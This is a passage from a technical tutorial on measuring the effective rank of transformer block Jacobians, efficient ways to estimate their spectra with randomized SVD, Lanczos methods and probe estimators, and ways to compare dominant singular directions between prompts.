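Take d = 4,096 and a branch that reads and writes along a single unit vector v, with R = 10vvᵀ. R has one nonzero singular value, so every measure gives 1. The block Jacobian J = I + R has one singular value of 11 and 4,095 of 1. Its energy is 121 + 4,095 = 4,216, and its participation ratio is

4,216²/(11⁴ + 4,095) ≈ 949

The stable rank of J is 34.8 and its entropy rank on squares is about 3,670, even though the learned part of the block responds to only one direction. The branch would have to be almost 100 times as strong as the skip connection along v before J's participation ratio fell to 2.

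In the earlier example, where R = 3vvᵀ, J's participation ratio was about 3,900. The two cases differ only in the size of R, so size explains the whole difference in participation ratio. In Llama 3.1 8B, the branch gets smaller relative to J as depth increases, and this alone could make J's effective rank rise.

The angle between the direction the branch reads and the direction it writes also affects J's participation ratio. R has effective rank 1 in each of the following cases. If R reads along v and writes along a perpendicular direction, still with size 10, J's participation ratio is about 1,215. If R = −10vvᵀ, it is about 1,640. If R = −vvᵀ, the branch erases v completely, and J's participation ratio is 4,095, almost the same as with no branch.

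Ipsen and Saibaba use a matrix of this kind, an identity with one enlarged entry, to show that stable rank behaves differently from exact rank. Deleting a column can never raise the exact rank, but if v is a coordinate axis, deleting its column from J raises the stable rank from 34.8 to 4,095 because it removes the largest singular value. The stable rank of a sum can also exceed the sum of the stable ranks. J and −R have stable ranks of 34.8 and 1, but their sum, the identity, has a stable rank of 4,096. No simple correction can therefore recover R's effective rank from J's, so computing it requires the matrix itself, or at least products with it.

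Which matrix to measure depends on the purpose. J is suited to studying how a disturbance passes through the block. Fernando and Guitchounts analyse R separately because the skip connection can hide how uneven the branch is. R is also the relevant matrix for compression, since the identity needs no storage and the size of a compressed substitute therefore depends on how many directions of R it has to keep.

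### Matching the measure to the question

Stable rank relates the gain of the top direction to the average gain. For a random input direction, the average squared stretch is the energy divided by d. The top direction's squared stretch is larger than this average by a factor of d divided by the stable rank. For the J above, that factor is 4,096/34.8, or about 118. Ipsen and Saibaba also relate stable rank to noise. If an input is a unit-length signal plus random noise with unit variance in every coordinate, the output's expected noise energy is at least the stable rank times its signal energy.

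Del Giudice advises against the order-infinity measure because it ignores every share except the largest. It gives 2 both for shares of ½ and ½ and for shares of ½, ¼ and ¼. This is a fair objection to using the measure to describe a spectrum, but it is weaker when the question is how far one direction stands out.

The participation ratio measures how widely the energy spreads across directions. If we pick two units of energy at random, the chance that they belong to the same direction is one divided by the participation ratio. A few dominant directions largely determine its value, so it gives a more cautious count than the entropy version. *BenchScope* (2026), a study of how many independent abilities a set of AI benchmarks measures, chooses it over that version for this reason.

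Entropy rank is more sensitive to the length of the tail. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which measures the variety of language models' answers, notes that the two measures usually move together but can differ in size when the tail is heavy. Del Giudice recommends the entropy version for general use. For Jacobians, this sensitivity is also a risk, because thousands of small singular values near the noise level can together produce a large entropy rank.

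The energy threshold is the most direct measure for compression. The best approximation that keeps k directions has a squared error equal to the energy of the directions it drops, so the 90% threshold rank is the number of directions needed to keep the squared error within 10% of the total energy. None of the three cutoff-free measures guarantees a particular approximation error.

### What every measure leaves out

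Except for threshold rank with an absolute cutoff, these measures don't change when a matrix is multiplied by a nonzero constant. A branch that barely alters the residual stream can therefore have the same effective rank as one that dominates it.

Rotating a Jacobian's singular vectors does not change its effective rank, as Roy and Vetterli prove for their version of the measure. Effective rank can therefore stay constant across prompts even when the singular vectors change completely from one prompt to the next.

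Stretching the coordinates unequally changes the effective rank. Ipsen and Saibaba show that multiplying by an invertible matrix can raise the stable rank to its maximum or lower it to its minimum without changing the exact rank. In the running example, shrinking the top output direction by a factor of 10 makes all the singular values equal to 1 and raises the three cutoff-free measures to 100.

Rescaling the residual stream before measuring a Jacobian matters if some coordinates normally vary much more than others. The usual calculation treats a step of length 1 as equally large in every direction, even if that step is routine in one coordinate and extreme in another. Statisticians face the same choice when they decide between a covariance matrix, which keeps each variable's scale, and a correlation matrix, which standardises it. Del Giudice advises stating which matrix the eigenvalues came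 from, and a paper that rescales the stream should say so too.

### The rank of an average and the average rank

Researchers who have Jacobians from many prompts can compute the effective rank of each and average the results, or average the matrices and compute the effective rank of the mean. Either method can give the larger value. Suppose two prompts give diagonal 2 × 2 Jacobians with diagonals (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each has a participation ratio of 1, but their mean has a participation ratio of 2. If the diagonals are instead (1, 1) and (1, −1), each matrix has a participation ratio of 2, but their mean has a participation ratio of 1 because the second entries cancel.

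A third procedure averages JᵀJ over the prompts and computes the measure from the eigenvalues of that average. Squared responses cannot cancel, so this pooled version gives 2 for both pairs. It counts the input directions that matter on at least some prompts. The Artificial Hivemind study makes the same distinction between pooled and averaged participation ratios for covariance matrices.

The skip connection complicates the comparison between per-prompt and mean Jacobians. Suppose J = I + R with d = 4,096, and on each of 100 prompts the branch is R = 10vvᵀ, where v is a unit vector orthogonal to those for the other prompts. Each J has a participation ratio of 949. Averaging leaves the identity unchanged but divides each branch term by 100, so the mean J has 100 singular values of 1.1, with the rest equal to 1, and a participation ratio of about 4,090. The participation ratio of R rises from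 1 for each prompt to 100 for the mean. Fernando and Guitchounts calculate participation ratios for individual inputs but take eigenvalues from the mean Jacobian.

### What to report beside the number

The most useful addition is the spectrum, ideally plotted as a curve of the energy held by the first k directions. Readers can then work out any threshold rank and see whether a low participation ratio comes from a steep decline or from one outlier above a flat tail. The matrix norm gives the scale, which the rank omits. The report should also say whether the matrix is J or R, whether the formula uses plain or squared singular values, and whether averaging came before or after the rank calculation.

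Truncation is easier to overlook. Many calculations keep only the largest singular values, which caps the effective rank at the number kept. Dropping the tail can lower the cutoff-free measures but never raise them. Keeping only the top 512 singular values of J = I + 10vvᵀ lowers the participation ratio from 949 to 26, and the entropy rank on squares from about 3,670 to about 250.

Fernando and Guitchounts truncated their products of Jacobians at 512 singular values, and their notes indicate that the spectrum for Llama's last block alone came from the same calculation. If so, that block's entropy rank of 436 is a lower bound, and the true value could be several times higher. Truncation affects the figure of 6.7 for all 32 blocks much less, because so few directions dominate the product.

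When the full matrix is available, a paper can report what share of its energy the retained singular values account for. The energy is the sum of the squared entries, so computing it requires no decomposition. Dividing this sum by σ₁² gives the exact stable rank, even if only a few singular values are retained.

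## Computing the spectrum of a large Jacobian

For d = 4,096, the Jacobian for each token pair takes up 67 megabytes. The Jacobians for all pairs among 128 tokens take up about 1.1 terabytes, or half that without the ones that are always zero. A modern GPU can decompose a single token-pair matrix in seconds. Computing the matrix's entries takes longer, because deep-learning software never stores a block's Jacobian and only computes its products with vectors. The number of products is therefore the natural measure of the compute required.

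### Products with a matrix that nobody has built

A Jacobian-vector product (JVP) is Jv, the first-order change in the output when the input moves along v. Forward-mode automatic differentiation computes it by tracking each intermediate value together with its rate of change along v. In the earlier example, f(x, y) = (4xy, 1.5(y² − x²)) at the point (1, 1), let v = (1, 0). The product xy changes at rate 1, so 4xy changes at rate 4. The square x² changes at rate 2, so the second output changes at rate −3. The result, (4, −3), is the first column of J.

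A vector-Jacobian product (VJP) is Jᵀw. Reverse mode computes it by running the function once, storing the intermediate values, and working backwards from the output to find how strongly each input affects the weighted sum w·f. For w = (1, 0) this gives (4, 4), the first row of J. Backpropagation is a VJP. Reverse mode needs memory for the stored values, but it can reuse them for many w.

In one example, *Linearized subspace refinement framework to expose hidden accuracy in trained neural networks* (Cao and Zhang, 2026) measured a JVP as taking two to four times as much computation as an ordinary forward pass.

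Some operations in deep-learning libraries support only reverse mode. For these, two reverse passes can replace a JVP if the library can differentiate its own backward pass. The first pass computes g(w) = Jᵀw for a placeholder w. Because g is linear, its Jacobian is Jᵀ whatever the value of w, so a VJP of g with the vector v gives (Jᵀ)ᵀv = Jv. In the example, g(w) = (4w₁ − 3w₂, 4w₁ + 3w₂). Its inner product with v = (1, 0) is 4w₁ − 3w₂, whose gradient with respect to w is (4, −3), as before.

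JVPs and VJPs can also be chained. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) studies how a change in a model's activations alters its next-token probabilities. The Jacobian J of the token scores has one row for every token in the vocabulary, which makes it inefficient to build. A JVP gives the change in the token scores, the derivative F of the softmax converts this into a change in probabilities, and a VJP multiplies the result by Jᵀ. Together, these steps multiply a vector by JᵀFJ without forming any of the large matrices.

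To isolate a token pair, we can use a vector that is zero at all positions but one. A JVP with v at input position j returns the resulting first-order change at every output position, and the part at position i is the token-pair Jacobian times v. A VJP with w at output position i returns a product for every input position, and the part at position j is the transpose of that Jacobian times w.

VJPs are enough to compute the Jacobians exactly. Seeding output position i with each of the d coordinate vectors in turn takes 4,096 VJPs and gives every row of the Jacobians from position i and all earlier positions. Ostrow and colleagues used reverse mode in this way to compute 768 Jacobians in each of four models. The largest model, Qwen3-14B, has a width of 5,120, so its Jacobians required about 3.9 million VJPs. They then kept only the top 100 singular values of each matrix because the rest, they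 reasoned, might be noise.

### Randomized SVD

Most questions about dominant directions concern a few dozen singular vectors, and those need far fewer products. Halko, Martinsson and Tropp (2009), in *Finding structure with randomness*, give the standard method. To find the k leading directions of R with p spare probes:

1. Draw k + p random vectors, the probes, with independent normal entries, and multiply each by R.
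2. Orthonormalise the results, which means replacing them with perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace. These are the columns of a matrix Q.
3. Multiply the columns by Rᵀ and orthonormalise, then multiply by R and orthonormalise again. This is one power iteration. Repeat it q times in all.
4. Multiply the columns of Q by Rᵀ. The results are the rows of a small matrix B = QᵀR.
5. Compute an ordinary SVD, B = ŨΣVᵀ. The first k columns of QŨ and V approximate the left and right singular vectors of R, and Σ holds the singular values.

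The method works because a random vector has components of similar size along all the right singular vectors. R multiplies each component by its singular value σ, so the result lies mostly along the left singular vectors with large σ. With q power iterations, each component is multiplied by σ^(2q + 1) instead. If q = 2 and one singular value is twice another, its component is multiplied by a factor 32 times as large.

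For a d × d matrix, Halko and colleagues prove that the error of the first two steps is, on average, at most C·σₖ₊₁, where

C = 1 + 4√(k + p)·√d/(p − 1)

The error is the largest singular value of R − QQᵀR. No matrix of rank k can have an error below σₖ₊₁, so C measures the accuracy lost to randomness. Using q power iterations reduces C to its (2q + 1)-th root. For k = 64, p = 10 and d = 4,096, the factor is 246 without power iterations, 6.3 with one and 3.0 with two. Cutting the result from 74 directions to 64 adds at most σ₆₅ to the error.

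Adding p spare probes takes little extra computation, and the chance of an error far above the average falls faster than exponentially as p rises. Halko and colleagues recommend setting p to 5 or 10.

The bound covers the matrix as a whole, not its individual singular vectors. If the tenth and eleventh singular values are nearly equal, two runs with different probes can return different mixtures of the two corresponding vectors. Running the method twice on the same prompt shows how much the directions vary by chance, which is useful to know before attributing a change in directions to a change of prompt. Apart from rounding error, the computed singular values are never larger than the true ones.

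Each probe needs 2q + 2 products. With k = 64 directions, 10 spare probes and q = 2 power iterations, the total is 74 × 6 = 444 products, half of them JVPs and half VJPs, compared with 4,096 for the exact matrix. The advantage shrinks as k grows. Fernando and Guitchounts kept 512 singular values, which would take 3,132 products with the same q and number of spare probes. For a single block, building the exact matrix takes only about 31% more products than that and gives the complete spectrum.

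Cao and Zhang timed three methods on a small network with four hidden layers of 32 units. Their Jacobian, taken with respect to the network's weights rather than its input, was roughly 2,000 × 3,300. At rank 400, an exact SVD took 16.37 seconds, 20 rounds of block power iteration took 1.22 seconds and randomized SVD took 0.18 seconds. They used the directions from each method to build corrections to the network, which were almost equally accurate across the three methods.

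That is a 91-fold speed-up, but a transformer block is unlikely to match it. In a network this small, the products take little time and the decomposition accounts for much of the total. The products take most of the time in a large model, so the speed-up should be closer to the ninefold ratio of the counts above. Cao and Zhang also used 50 spare probes and no power iterations, which is safe only when the singular values fall quickly.

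### Why the identity gets in the way

Tropp and Webber (2023), in *Randomized algorithms for low-rank matrix approximation*, show that randomized SVD can be very inaccurate when the singular values fall slowly. They took a 10,000 × 10,000 diagonal matrix, with diagonal entries 1, 0.905, 0.819 and so on, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to every entry. The noise in each entry is small, but across all 100 million entries it accounts for about 99% of the matrix's energy. With 100 probes and no power iterations, randomized SVD returned 0.270 for the top-left entry, whose true value was 1.001. With 1,000 probes it returned 0.779. Power iteration with 100 probes gave 0.997 after five multiplications.

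In a block Jacobian J = I + R, the identity acts like noise when randomized SVD is used to find the top singular directions of R. For example, if R = 0.5vvᵀ at d = 4,096, J has one singular value of 1.5 and 4,095 singular values of 1. Randomized SVD on J with 74 probes and two power iterations uses 444 products, but it estimates the top singular value as about 1.28, and the squared cosine between the estimated output direction and v is only about 0.5. Applying randomized SVD to R instead recovers v exactly with a single probe.

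The remedy is to decompose R = J − I, which requires no extra Jacobian products because Rv = Jv − v and Rᵀw = Jᵀw − w. The Jacobian of a later token's output with respect to an earlier token's input contains no identity term, so it doesn't need this correction.

If R is close to the sum of the k terms that the SVD kept, the spectrum of J is then easy to recover. The left and right singular vectors of those terms span a subspace of at most 2k dimensions, with orthonormal basis W. J acts as the small matrix WᵀJW on this subspace and as the identity outside it. The singular values of J are those of the small matrix, plus a 1 for each remaining dimension. For k = 64, this takes an SVD of a matrix no larger than 128 × 128.

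R itself can have a flat spectrum. More power iterations then help find its leading directions, but the measured effective rank still cannot exceed the number of singular values kept.

### Power iteration and Lanczos methods

Power iteration keeps only the latest block of vectors, while block Krylov methods keep every block and compute the best approximation in their combined subspace. The Lanczos method is the version with a single starting vector z. It multiplies repeatedly by RᵀR, makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones, and collects the coefficients in a small tridiagonal matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the squared singular values of R.

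In Tropp and Webber's error bounds, the logarithm of the relative error shrinks as 1/q for power iteration and as 1/q² for block Krylov, where q is the number of multiplications. In their example, power iteration might need 100 multiplications where block Krylov needs 10.

Power iteration and block Krylov differ little when the number of multiplications is small. With 74 probes, a target of 64 directions, d = 4,096 and the worst case of a completely flat tail, their bounds on the root-mean-square error after six rounds of multiplication (444 products) are 2.8σ₆₅ for power iteration and 2.9σ₆₅ for block Krylov. After ten rounds, the bounds are 1.8σ₆₅ and 1.3σ₆₅. On their noisy matrix, block Krylov returned 0.999 after five multiplications, slightly better than power iteration's 0.997. Block Krylov's main drawback is that it must store extra blocks, but at this width they take up only a few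 megabytes.

The number of vectors per block is a separate choice. *Does block size matter in randomized block Krylov low-rank approximation?* (Chen, Epperly and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any block size from 1 to k, about k/√ε matrix-vector products, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to get a rank-k approximation with error within a factor of 1 + ε of the best possible. In the paper's test on a 2,000 × 2,000 matrix at rank 200, smaller blocks needed fewer products, but blocks of 20 took the least time because multiplying a matrix by many vectors at once is much faster than multiplying by them one after another. On a laptop, multiplying by 200 vectors together was nine times as fast. The same should hold for JVPs and VJPs, since a GPU can send a batch of probes through a transformer block together.

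Halko and colleagues warn that the basic Lanczos method is numerically unstable. Rounding errors gradually make its vectors lose orthogonality, which produces duplicates of singular values it has already found. Reorthogonalizing each new vector against all the earlier ones prevents this, and the extra work is negligible for a few dozen vectors.

Some uses, such as steering a model along its most sensitive direction, need only the top singular value and its vectors. Power iteration with a single vector is enough for these, at two products per round. Each round multiplies the component along the second singular vector, relative to the top one, by (σ₂/σ₁)². If σ₂ is 95% of σ₁, 36% of that component remains after ten rounds. The estimate of σ₁ will be close by then, but the estimated direction may still be inaccurate.

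### Effective rank without an SVD

Random probes can estimate some effective ranks directly. Let z be a random vector whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then the average of ‖Rz‖² is Σσᵢ² and the average of ‖RᵀRz‖² is Σσᵢ⁴, so

participation ratio ≈ (average of ‖Rz‖²)² / (average of ‖RᵀRz‖²)

Each probe z requires one JVP and one VJP. The 2 × 2 Jacobian J from before, with rows (4, 4) and (−3, 3), is small enough to check by hand. For z = (1, 1), the squared lengths of Jz and JᵀJz are 64 and 2,048. For z = (1, −1), they are 36 and 648. The averages are 50 and 1,348, which equal the sum of the squared singular values, 32 + 18, and the sum of their fourth powers, 32² + 18². The participation ratio is 2,500/1,348, or about 1.85.

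With normal probes, the relative variance of a single ‖Rz‖² is 2 divided by the participation ratio. If the participation ratio is 100, 30 probes give the energy to within about 3%. When a few directions dominate, the estimates become much noisier, especially the estimate of Σσᵢ⁴. In the running example of one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, the standard error of that estimate is 140% with one probe and still 14% with 100.

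Combining the two approaches solves this problem. A randomized SVD first finds the dominant right singular vectors, whose contribution is computed exactly. Removing those directions from every probe then leaves only the remainder for the probes to estimate. In the running example, removing one direction cuts the standard error of a single probe from 140% to 0.14%.

The energy estimate and the 64 computed singular values together give the stable rank. They also give the 90% threshold rank if it is 64 or less.

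*Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues, 2026) estimates a related measure, (Σσᵢ)²/Σσᵢ², with VJPs alone, to detect when an image generator is reproducing its training data. Random probes can't estimate the sum of the singular values as simply as the sum of their squares, so the paper replaces the former with the trace of the Jacobian. The replacement is reasonable for the paper's models because their Jacobian is nearly symmetric and its eigenvalues mostly share one sign. A transformer's R need not have either property. For example, if R = uvᵀ with u perpendicular to v, its trace is zero however large R is.

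The entropy rank takes more work because it involves a logarithm. With S = Σσᵢ², the definition becomes

ln(entropy rank) = ln S − (1/S) Σ σᵢ² ln σᵢ²

Lanczos quadrature estimates the last sum, Σ σᵢ² ln σᵢ², by running s steps of the Lanczos method on RᵀR from each of several random probes z. Each run produces an s × s tridiagonal matrix with eigenvalues θⱼ. The estimate from one probe is ‖z‖² Σ ωⱼθⱼ ln θⱼ, where ωⱼ is the squared first entry of the unit eigenvector for θⱼ, and the average over probes approaches the sum. The result for each probe would be exact if θ ln θ were replaced by a polynomial of degree at most 2s − 1. The same runs also give S and Σσᵢ⁴, and therefore the participation ratio. A simple way to choose the number of steps and probes is to increase both until the estimate settles.

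The table gives typical computational requirements at d = 4,096. The last column counts the products that cannot start until earlier ones finish, because a GPU can only run products in parallel if they don't depend on each other.

| Goal | Method and settings | Products | Rounds in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | one VJP per output coordinate | 4,096 | 1 |
| Top 64 directions | randomized SVD, 10 spare probes, 2 power iterations | 444 | 6 |
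| Top direction | power iteration, 10 rounds | 20 | 20 |
| Participation ratio | 30 probes | 60 | 2 |
| Entropy rank | Lanczos quadrature, 10 probes, 25 steps | 500 | 50 |

Computing the exact matrices for all 32 blocks of a model on 1,000 prompts takes 131 million products, compared with 14 million for the randomized SVDs and 1.9 million for the participation ratios. Fitting an averaged Jacobian also multiplies the computation by the number of inputs.

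Computing the exact matrix is often the better way to get the entropy rank at a handful of inputs. It takes about eight times as many products as the quadrature, but it needs only one round of them and has no sampling error.

### Precision and attention kernels

Language models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, which is too coarse for a Jacobian. The diagonal entries of J are often close to 1, and just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0078 apart. In an R of the same overall size as the identity, the typical entry is 1/64, or about 0.016, so rounding J before subtracting the identity can cause large relative errors in R's diagonal. Converting the weights and the calculation to 32-bit numbers avoids this.

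Some GPUs can reduce the precision further by multiplying 32-bit matrices in TF32, a format that keeps 10 of the 23 fraction bits, unless the user turns this off.

Power iterations magnify rounding errors. Halko and colleagues estimate that without orthonormalisation between multiplications, q power iterations lose all singular values below about μ^(1/(2q+1)) times the largest, σ₁, where μ is the relative precision of the arithmetic. For q = 2, that is about 4% of σ₁ in full 32-bit arithmetic and 25% in TF32. Orthonormalising after every multiplication, as in the steps above, removes the problem with little extra computation.

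The final SVD has a similar shortcut with a similar risk. Instead of decomposing a wide matrix B, one can find the eigenvalues of the much smaller BBᵀ. *Sven* (Bright-Thonney, Harvey and colleagues, 2026), a method for training neural networks, uses this shortcut to avoid storing a very wide Jacobian of the training loss. But the eigenvalues of BBᵀ are the squares of the singular values of B, so in 32-bit arithmetic, singular values below about 0.03% of σ₁ are lost to rounding error. At d = 4,096, B is small enough to decompose directly.

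Fast attention implementations fuse the whole attention calculation into one GPU program, or kernel, that never stores the full matrix of attention weights. Many of these kernels have a hand-written backward pass but no rule for forward mode or for differentiating the backward pass, so both ways of computing a JVP fail. The choice of kernel may also depend on the hardware. Ostrow and colleagues computed their exact Jacobians using unfused attention and 32-bit weights.

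### Checking the result

Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) took all of these precautions and reported how well they worked in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*. They studied small networks that solve Sudoku puzzles by repeatedly updating a hidden state. The attention-based network's state has 99,328 numbers across 97 positions, so the full Jacobian of one update would fill about 39 gigabytes. They estimated its largest singular value with ten rounds of power iteration, using JVPs and VJPs in 32-bit arithmetic with TF32 off and unfused attention. Before differentiating, they confirmed that their modified code reproduced the 32-bit forward pass exactly.

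In one study, 98.6% of 1,100 estimates met the convergence criterion, a relative change in σ₁ of less than 0.001. The researchers also compared ‖Jᵀu‖ with σ₁, since the two must be equal if u and v are true singular vectors. Their ratio stayed within 1.3% of 1.

These checks are more informative about the singular value than about the direction. After a power iteration, u is defined as Jv/σ₁, so the ratio ‖Jᵀu‖/σ₁ equals 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle between v and Jᵀu, the direction that the next iteration would give. A ratio of 1.013 corresponds to an angle of about 9 degrees. An error of that size hardly matters for the growth rates that Krishna and colleagues studied, but it could matter when comparing directions between prompts. A stricter check is the length of Jᵀu − σv relative to σ, which would be 16% here. It requires one VJP per direction.

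For a randomized SVD, Halko and colleagues give a test of the whole approximation that takes little compute. The test multiplies a few fresh random vectors by R and measures the part of each result that lies outside the span of Q. Eight times the length of the longest such part exceeds the true error with probability at least 1 − 10⁻ʳ, where r is the number of fresh vectors. With five extra JVPs, the chance that the error is larger than this estimate is at most 1 in 100,000.

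Comparing w·(Rv) with (Rᵀw)·v for random v and w can reveal mistakes in the code. The two numbers should agree up to rounding, but they will differ if the JVP and the VJP use different token positions. They can still agree if both products come from the same wrong function, such as a block run without the rest of the prompt.

A finite-difference check catches that kind of error because it runs the actual model. It moves the input by a small step ε in each direction along v and compares (f(x + εv) − f(x − εv))/(2ε) with Jv. Halving ε should cut the discrepancy to about a quarter, until ε is so small that rounding error dominates. Krishna and colleagues used a one-sided version along the top singular vector, with a step of 0.01% of the state's length. The median ratio of observed growth after one update to the estimated σ₁ was 1.00.

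## How to compare dominant directions between two inputs

Let R and R′ be a block's branch Jacobians on two prompts, and suppose we have the leading singular values and vectors of each. To check whether the same directions dominate, it is safer to compare whole subspaces, or to weight each direction by its singular value, than to take the cosine between the two top singular vectors, which can be zero even when R and R′ are almost identical. The result also depends heavily on which inputs we compare, and its interpretation depends heavily on what score unrelated Jacobians would get.

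### Why single vectors mislead

An SVD determines each pair of singular vectors only up to sign, because σuvᵀ stays the same if u and v both change sign. Software may return either version, so the cosine between two copies of the same direction can be −1. Taking the absolute value of the cosine removes this sign ambiguity.

Nearly equal singular values are a bigger problem, because a small change in the matrix can then turn the top direction by a large angle. Let R have rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1.00), and let R′ have rows (1.005, 0.005) and (0.005, 1.005). Both matrices have singular values of 1.01 and 1.00, and for any input of length 1, their outputs differ by at most 0.0071. Yet the top input direction is (1, 0) for R and (1, 1)/√2 for R′, 45 degrees away. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020), a monograph on matrix methods in statistics, uses a pair of this form to show that the angle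 can be 45 degrees however small the change in the matrix. Swapping the two diagonal entries of R turns the top direction by 90 degrees and changes the output for an input of length 1 by at most 0.01.

In all three matrices, the top two vectors span the same plane. The individual vectors carry almost no information, because each matrix stretches every direction in the plane by nearly the same factor.

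### Principal angles and subspace overlap

Let V and V′ be the d × k matrices whose columns are the top k right singular vectors of R and R′. The columns of each matrix span a subspace. The singular values of the k × k matrix VᵀV′, unlike the difference V − V′, don't depend on which orthonormal basis we choose for each subspace. They all lie between 0 and 1, and each is the cosine of a principal angle between the subspaces. The smallest principal angle is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The next is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to that pair, again one from each subspace, and so on.

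Subspace overlap is the mean squared cosine:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ)/k = ‖VᵀV′‖_F²/k

Here ‖·‖_F² is the sum of the squared entries, so computing the overlap doesn't require the angles. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones.

A random unit vector has, on average, k/d of its squared length inside any fixed k-dimensional subspace, so k/d is the overlap expected by chance. For k = 64 and d = 4,096, this is 0.016, with a standard deviation of only about 0.0003. An overlap of 0.03 would be overwhelming evidence against chance, but the two subspaces would still have almost nothing in common, so the size of the overlap is more informative than its statistical significance.

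The chance level depends on whether the cosines of the principal angles are squared. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions have a mean squared cosine of 0.016 but a mean cosine of about 0.11, and their smallest principal angle is about 76 degrees. The chance level also rises with the subspace dimension k, and at k = 2,048 the mean squared cosine between random subspaces is 0.5.

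An overlap of 0.5 can mean that the subspaces share half their directions and are perpendicular in the rest, or that all the principal angles are 45 degrees. Plotting the cosines of the principal angles in order distinguishes the two cases. Some papers report only the largest principal angle, which is a much stricter measure. If two 64-dimensional subspaces share 63 directions and their remaining directions are perpendicular, the largest angle is 90 degrees but the overlap is 0.98.

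### How far a change can turn a subspace

Wedin's theorem, from 1972, limits the rotation. Let E = R′ − R, let ‖E‖ be the largest singular value of E, and let σₖ and σₖ₊₁ be singular values of R. The proof in *Spectral Methods for Data Science* gives the bound

sin θ_max ≤ ‖E‖/(σₖ − σₖ₊₁ − ‖E‖)

for the largest principal angle, on both the input side and the output side, provided that ‖E‖ is smaller than the gap σₖ − σₖ₊₁. For a small change, the bound is roughly the size of the change divided by the gap. It is informative only if ‖E‖ is less than half the gap, because a sine can never exceed 1.

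In the example above, the gap after the top direction is 0.01 and ‖E‖ is 0.0071, so the theorem allows any rotation. If the matrix had a third singular value of 0.5 and we compared the top two directions together, the gap would be 0.5 and the bound would be 0.8 degrees.

The singular values are stable even without a gap between them. Weyl's inequality bounds the change in each one by ‖E‖, even when the singular directions rotate by a large angle.

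A smoothly falling spectrum has no good place to cut. If σᵢ = 10/√i, then σ₆₄ is 1.250 and σ₆₅ is 1.240, so a change in the Jacobian of only 0.05% of σ₁ makes the bound useless for k = 64. Even then, the change mostly mixes directions on either side of the cut, such as the 64th and 65th, and leaves the leading ones nearly in place. It helps to cut at a visible gap if there is one, and otherwise to report the overlap at several values of k.

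*Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) derives an alternative to Wedin's bound for random noise, because Wedin's bound becomes loose or vacuous when the gap between singular values is small compared with the noise. But a new prompt changes a Jacobian systematically, so a theorem about random noise can't replace measuring the angles between the dominant directions.

### The coupling score

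Aubry and colleagues compare branch Jacobians by asking whether the singular vectors of one diagonalise the other. Let U′ and V′ hold the top K left and right singular vectors of R′, and let S be the diagonal matrix of the top K singular values of R. The Aubry and colleagues score is

A = U′ᵀRV′

c = 1 − ‖A − S‖_F/(σ₁ + … + σ_K)

If R and R′ have the same singular vectors in the same order, A equals S and c is 1. Nonzero off-diagonal entries in A mean that R maps an input direction of R′ partly onto output directions other than the one R′ pairs it with.

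The score avoids both problems of comparing single vectors. Flipping the signs of both u′ and v′ in a pair leaves the diagonal of A unchanged and changes only the signs of other entries. In the example with singular values of 1.01 and 1.00, c is 0.995 for K = 2, even though the top vectors are 45 degrees apart.

The coupling score also detects sign reversals, which subspace overlap misses. If R′ = −R, the input and output subspaces are identical, so both overlaps are 1. But the block responds in the opposite direction, so for K = 1 the coupling score is −1.

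Unrelated Jacobians do not score 0, however. If the directions have nothing in common, A is zero and

c = 1 − √(σ₁² + … + σ_K²)/(σ₁ + … + σ_K)

If the K singular values are equal, unrelated matrices score 1 − 1/√K, or 0.68 for K = 10. Aubry and colleagues use K = 10 for some measurements and a tenth of d for others. At d = 4,096, a tenth is 409 directions, and unrelated matrices with equal singular values would score 0.95. Steeper spectra give lower scores, so interpreting a score of 0.9 requires knowing the singular values. The general definition from Aubry and colleagues also allows division by √(σ₁² + … + σ_K²), which makes the score 0 when A is zero.

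Coupling takes the singular values from R and only the directions from R′, so swapping the two matrices can change the result. Both versions are worth computing.

### The energy-weighted score

Skifstad and colleagues generalise this method but use only the left singular vectors. For the top m directions of two Jacobians, Skifstad and colleagues compute

similarity = ‖(UΣ)ᵀ(U′Σ′)‖_* / (‖Σ‖_F ‖Σ′‖_F)

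where Σ and Σ′ are diagonal matrices of singular values and ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Without Σ and Σ′, the numerator would be the sum of the cosines of the principal angles. Including them multiplies each direction by its singular value before the comparison. The score is 1 if the output directions match and the singular values are proportional, and 0 if the output subspaces are perpendicular.

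The weighting also solves the problem of nearly equal singular values, because swapping two such directions barely changes the numerator. Skifstad and colleagues warn that m must stay far below d, because two subspaces that nearly fill the space can't differ much.

This warning is especially important here because the Jacobians include the skip connection. Take J = I + 3vvᵀ and J′ = I + 3v′v′ᵀ, where d = 4,096 and v and v′ are perpendicular unit vectors. The branches share no direction, but comparing all directions (m = d) gives a score of 0.998. A smaller m doesn't entirely solve the problem. For m = 64, the top directions of J are v and 63 arbitrary vectors from the thousands with a singular value of 1, so the score partly depends on how the software breaks ties.

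### Weighting can reverse the verdict

Suppose two branch Jacobians each have one singular value of 10 and nine of 1. The table compares four cases. Directions that the matrices share match on both the input and output sides, and any direction they do not share is perpendicular to all the directions of the other matrix.

| What the two matrices share | Subspace overlap | Energy-weighted score | Coupling, divided by the sum | Coupling, divided by the root of the summed squares |
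|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| only the direction of size 10 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| only the nine directions of size 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

If the matrices share only the top direction, the weighted score is 100/109, or about 0.92, while the unweighted overlap is 0.10. The same pair of Jacobians can therefore look almost identical under the weighted score and almost unrelated under the unweighted one.

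The weighted score is useful for studying the typical response, because when small random changes enter both blocks, most of the output energy falls along the shared direction. To study the weaker directions, which hold little energy but may carry token-specific information, unweighted overlap is more suitable. The two numbers are best reported together, because a weighted score of 0.92 could also come from a single direction that appears on every prompt for an uninteresting reason.

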